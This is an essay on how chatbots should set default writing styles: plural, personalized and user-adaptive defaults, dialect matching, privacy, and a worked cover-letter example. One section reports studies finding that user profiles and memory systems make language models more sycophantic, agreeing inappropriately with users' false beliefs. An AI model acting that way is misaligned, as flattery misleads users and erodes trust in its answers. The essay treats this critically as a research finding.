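OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public consultation on the company's Model Spec with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others.

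This is more than most companies have done, but OpenAI learned little about style from it. The company chose the requests itself, to bring out differences over values. It required participants to read English, which excluded many of the people with the strongest interest in how a chatbot handles other languages. It also didn't check with participants that its proposed changes matched what they had meant. And it asked only which answers they wanted from a chatbot, not which emails and essays they would like to receive from other people who use one.

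OpenAI concludes that future work could define several defaults, "each reflecting different perspectives and value systems". Someone would then have to decide which ones to offer. Country is the easiest way to divide users but a poor one, since a lawyer in Chennai and a teenager in Delhi may write very differently. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories reduce people to stereotypes. They also ask whom a general chatbot should represent, a question that is harder to answer when there are a billion users in every kind of job.

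Letting users pick from a menu avoids assigning people to groups, but somebody still chooses, orders and names the options. The option that comes first, or has the most attractive name, will get extra users. Sunstein notes that active choosing becomes more like a default as the person presenting the options becomes less neutral.

Cost is a weaker objection to offering several default styles than it may seem. Fisher and colleagues point out that a developer can adapt a model by training only a small part of it or by changing the system prompt. The expensive part is testing. Experiments suggest that some ways of making a model warmer also make it less accurate, so a developer with eight default styles has to test all eight for accuracy and safety, and repeat the tests after every update.

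### User-adaptive defaults

Personalization is the most extreme form of plural defaults because each user gets their own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism in which the model follows one user's values. It doesn't require sorting users into groups or offering them a menu. It also arguably preserves variety best, since each person's default can resemble their own style.

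Sunstein compares personalized defaults to the choices people make for each other every day, such as a husband ordering for his wife at a restaurant. The husband spares her a decision and usually gets it right. A good personal default likewise serves autonomy by leaving people free to think about something else. But the husband's choice works because he knows his wife well, wants her to enjoy the meal, and will be told if he is wrong.

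Sunstein concedes that people learn less from personalized defaults than from choosing. Someone who always gets the style she likes may never find out that another one works better with her clients. A default based on past choices also gives people more of the same. *Affording Choice*, a discussion of Sunstein's work in the New Rambler Review, says this is easy to fix by building some diversity into the prediction. For instance, a chatbot might occasionally offer a second version in another style.

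Sycophancy is harder to fix. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user's profile makes models more likely to agree inappropriately, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also associates memory profiles with more agreement, although not in every model. Profiles had no such effect on Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was bad at building them, and GPT-5.1 did not become more sycophantic when it had information about the user. The study suggests that models often personalize by mirroring the user, and that this easily turns into agreement.

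How a chatbot remembers earlier conversations seems to affect its sycophancy, as does how much it remembers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which select pieces of earlier conversations and store them. Models with these systems were more sycophantic than models given the earlier conversations themselves, and much of the increase came from the step that selects what to store. The paper proposes, among other remedies, storing the chatbot's replies as well as the user's remarks. If only the user's remarks are stored, the memory may contain a mistaken belief without the chatbot's correction.

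These experiments mostly concern facts and opinions. *OP-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether a model agrees with false statements related to the user's profile, exaggerated claims about values, and memories that the user never shared. None of the three studies isolates a memory such as "prefers short paragraphs", and it is not obvious why such a memory would make a model agree that the user's business plan is sound. The danger comes from storing style preferences together with facts and opinions, and letting the model work out what the user would like to hear.

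### Wrong guesses, privacy and shared conventions

A model that adapts to its users can also misjudge them. Kou and colleagues tried to teach a small model to match its users by adding preference pairs in which the better reply was always the one in dialect. With enough of these pairs, the model matched users more, but it also began using dialect features with people who had written in standard English. In one run, its replies to Singlish speakers had more than nine times as many of the trained features as the speakers' own messages, which would probably feel like mockery to them. The researchers then used pairs that also penalized overusing dialect or using it with someone who hadn't. The model matched its users about as well, with no detectable increase in dialect for people who wrote standard English.

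Even a statistically accurate guess can be objectionable. Sunstein gives the example of a state default for married names that follows what most people choose, and so presumes that women change their names on marriage and men don't. He expects that an American court would strike this down as discriminatory, however accurate it was. A chatbot that wrote more deferential emails for users with Indian names would be open to the same objection, even if the average Indian user preferred them.

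A good guess requires information, and Sunstein acknowledges that collecting it raises privacy questions. These questions apply to style too, because researchers can partly predict traits such as personality and political party from someone's writing. A short list of instructions that the user wrote and can edit reveals far less than a profile built from two years of conversations.

Adapting to each user also weakens shared conventions, though probably only to a limited extent. Readers of contracts, safety reports and tax letters benefit from finding the same things in the same places. If a chatbot laid out each accident report to suit the engineer who wrote it, investigators would have to search every report from scratch. The case for following a user's taste is much stronger for text that only she reads than for text she sends to others.

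*Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), an early paper on the limits of personalization by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, lists benefits and risks for individuals and for society. The risks include loss of privacy for individuals and polarization for society. The paper proposes three tiers of control. The law sets restrictions that nobody can change, the company that provides the model adds its own within the law, and users can adjust whatever is left. Applied to style, this would leave users almost complete freedom, since hardly any law concerns layout or formality. It would be up to the company to prohibit adjustments that make a doubtful answer sound certain.

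### One applicant and two cover letters

Suppose a software engineer in Pune is applying for two jobs. One is at an American company, whose recruiter likes short, confident letters. The other is at an old, family-owned Indian manufacturer, where the head of department expects more formality. For each job, she gives a chatbot her CV and the advertisement and asks for a cover letter. Her best achievement is that she and four colleagues reduced failed payments by 40%.

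With one default for everyone, both letters have much the same style, and the experiments with Indian writers suggest it would be closer to American than to Indian English. "I cut failed payments by 40%" may please the American recruiter and strike the Indian manager as boastful. The applicant at least knows what she'll get and can learn to correct it. Recruiters can compare candidates without being distracted by their English, but they learn less about each candidate from the letters. Writing styles also become less varied, both because the letters are alike and because even a letter from one Indian to another sounds American. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review a study that found a similar pattern in college applications, where essays written by AI resembled those of affluent applicants and varied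 less within groups.

Plural defaults help the applicant if she can choose between them. She picks a brisk style for the American letter and a formal one for the Indian letter, in which she has "had the opportunity to contribute to a project that reduced failed payments by 40%". Both readers get what they expect. If the developer assigns a style by country, she gets the formal one for both letters, and it doesn't suit the American application, where she may most need help with local expectations. Plural defaults preserve two styles where a single default would leave one, though formal Indian letters may all come to resemble each other.

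A default that adapts to her could make both letters sound like her, which would be best for variety, but whether it does depends on what the model has learned from. If it has only her hurried questions about code, typed half in English and half in Marathi, it has no example of how she writes to an employer. If the main fact in its memory is that she is Indian, it may fall back on a stereotype. Even a perfect imitation of her style could be wrong for one of the readers.

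The trouble in every version is that a cover letter has to suit its reader, not its writer, and the best evidence about the reader in the conversation is the job advertisement. Even the firm's nationality could mislead, since a Bengaluru start-up that sells to Americans may want the brisk letter. So the most helpful chatbot would take the level of formality from the advertisement and the phrasing from something the applicant had written herself, and ask her if the two conflicted. A job application is important enough to justify one question, and unlike most questions about style, she can probably answer it.

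The example also shows that style can't be fully separated from truth. Five people reduced the failed payments, so "I cut" gives her all the credit, while "contribute to" may give her less than she deserves. A chatbot that switches between the two sentences to suit the reader changes what she is claiming. "Four colleagues and I cut failed payments by 40%" would be true and just as brisk.

### Adaptive form with fixed standards

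That suggests combining the approaches, with the form of an answer free to adapt and its accuracy and candour held constant. Fisher and colleagues write their requirement that a model treat all users alike as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the answer to question x should be about the same whatever the model knows about the user. For style, the rule could apply to the substance alone:

substance of M(x|K) ≈ substance of M(x|L)

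One user might get a list and another might get two friendly paragraphs, but both should get the same facts, recommendation and degree of doubt. Someone whose circumstances differ in a way that matters should get different advice. OpenAI's distinction between guidelines on tone and firmer rules on objectivity has a similar purpose.

Paired requests like those of Kou and colleagues could test whether a model keeps the content of its replies the same when it adapts its style. Testers would ask the same thing in two dialects, or with two different saved style preferences, and have people compare the content of the replies. A model that told one user to see a doctor today and the other to consider seeing one at some point would fail. Some features would be hard to classify as style or content. Confidence is part of tone, but it would have to stay fixed because readers rely on it. Indirectness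 is even harder to classify, because a deferential email can put a refusal so gently that the reader misses it, but in some offices a plainer refusal would be rude.

A combination would also need a starting point for users the model knows nothing about. A plain, widely readable style, labelled as such, is reasonable. The model can then adapt as users say what they want, giving their stated preferences more weight than its inferences. Documents with fixed conventions, such as safety reports, would follow them regardless of the author's taste.

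Sourati and colleagues review technical remedies for convergence. Researchers have tried prompts with more varied examples, training that matches the spread of human answers, feedback training designed to keep variety, datasets from particular cultures, and groups of simulated speakers with contrasting views. Sourati and colleagues are not very hopeful about these remedies, because they judge that the harm from homogenization documented so far outweighs the evidence of success in preventing it. They cite evidence that training after the first stage mostly changes surface patterns and leaves the influence of the original texts in place. They also ask whether the added variety reflects how real people live and talk or is artificial.

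The first of these doubts applies less to style than to ideas. Style consists largely of surface patterns, and models seem able to produce styles that they don't use by default. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B to reply in African American English, it used the variety's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with under 1% in its ordinary replies. These rates don't measure whether the replies sounded right to people who speak the variety, so the second doubt applies in full.

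The review also raises some user-side remedies as research questions. People could wait to use a chatbot until they have ideas of their own, or a writing tool could show them what the model has changed. The applicant could write a rough letter first and ask for corrections, with each change marked so that she can reject it. Neither remedy requires the developer to know anything about her. Both take time, so someone with thirty applications to send by Friday will probably accept the default.
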